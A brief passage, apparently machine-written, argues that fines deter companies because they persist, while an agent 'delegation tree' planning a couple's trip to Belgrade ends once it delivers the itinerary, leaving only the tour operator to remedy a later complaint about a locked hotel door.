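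A fine influences a company because the company expects to be in business next year. The couple's delegation tree ends when it delivers the itinerary, weeks before they reach Belgrade. By the time they complain about the locked door, only the tour operator can still pay for another hotel or change how the next trip is planned.
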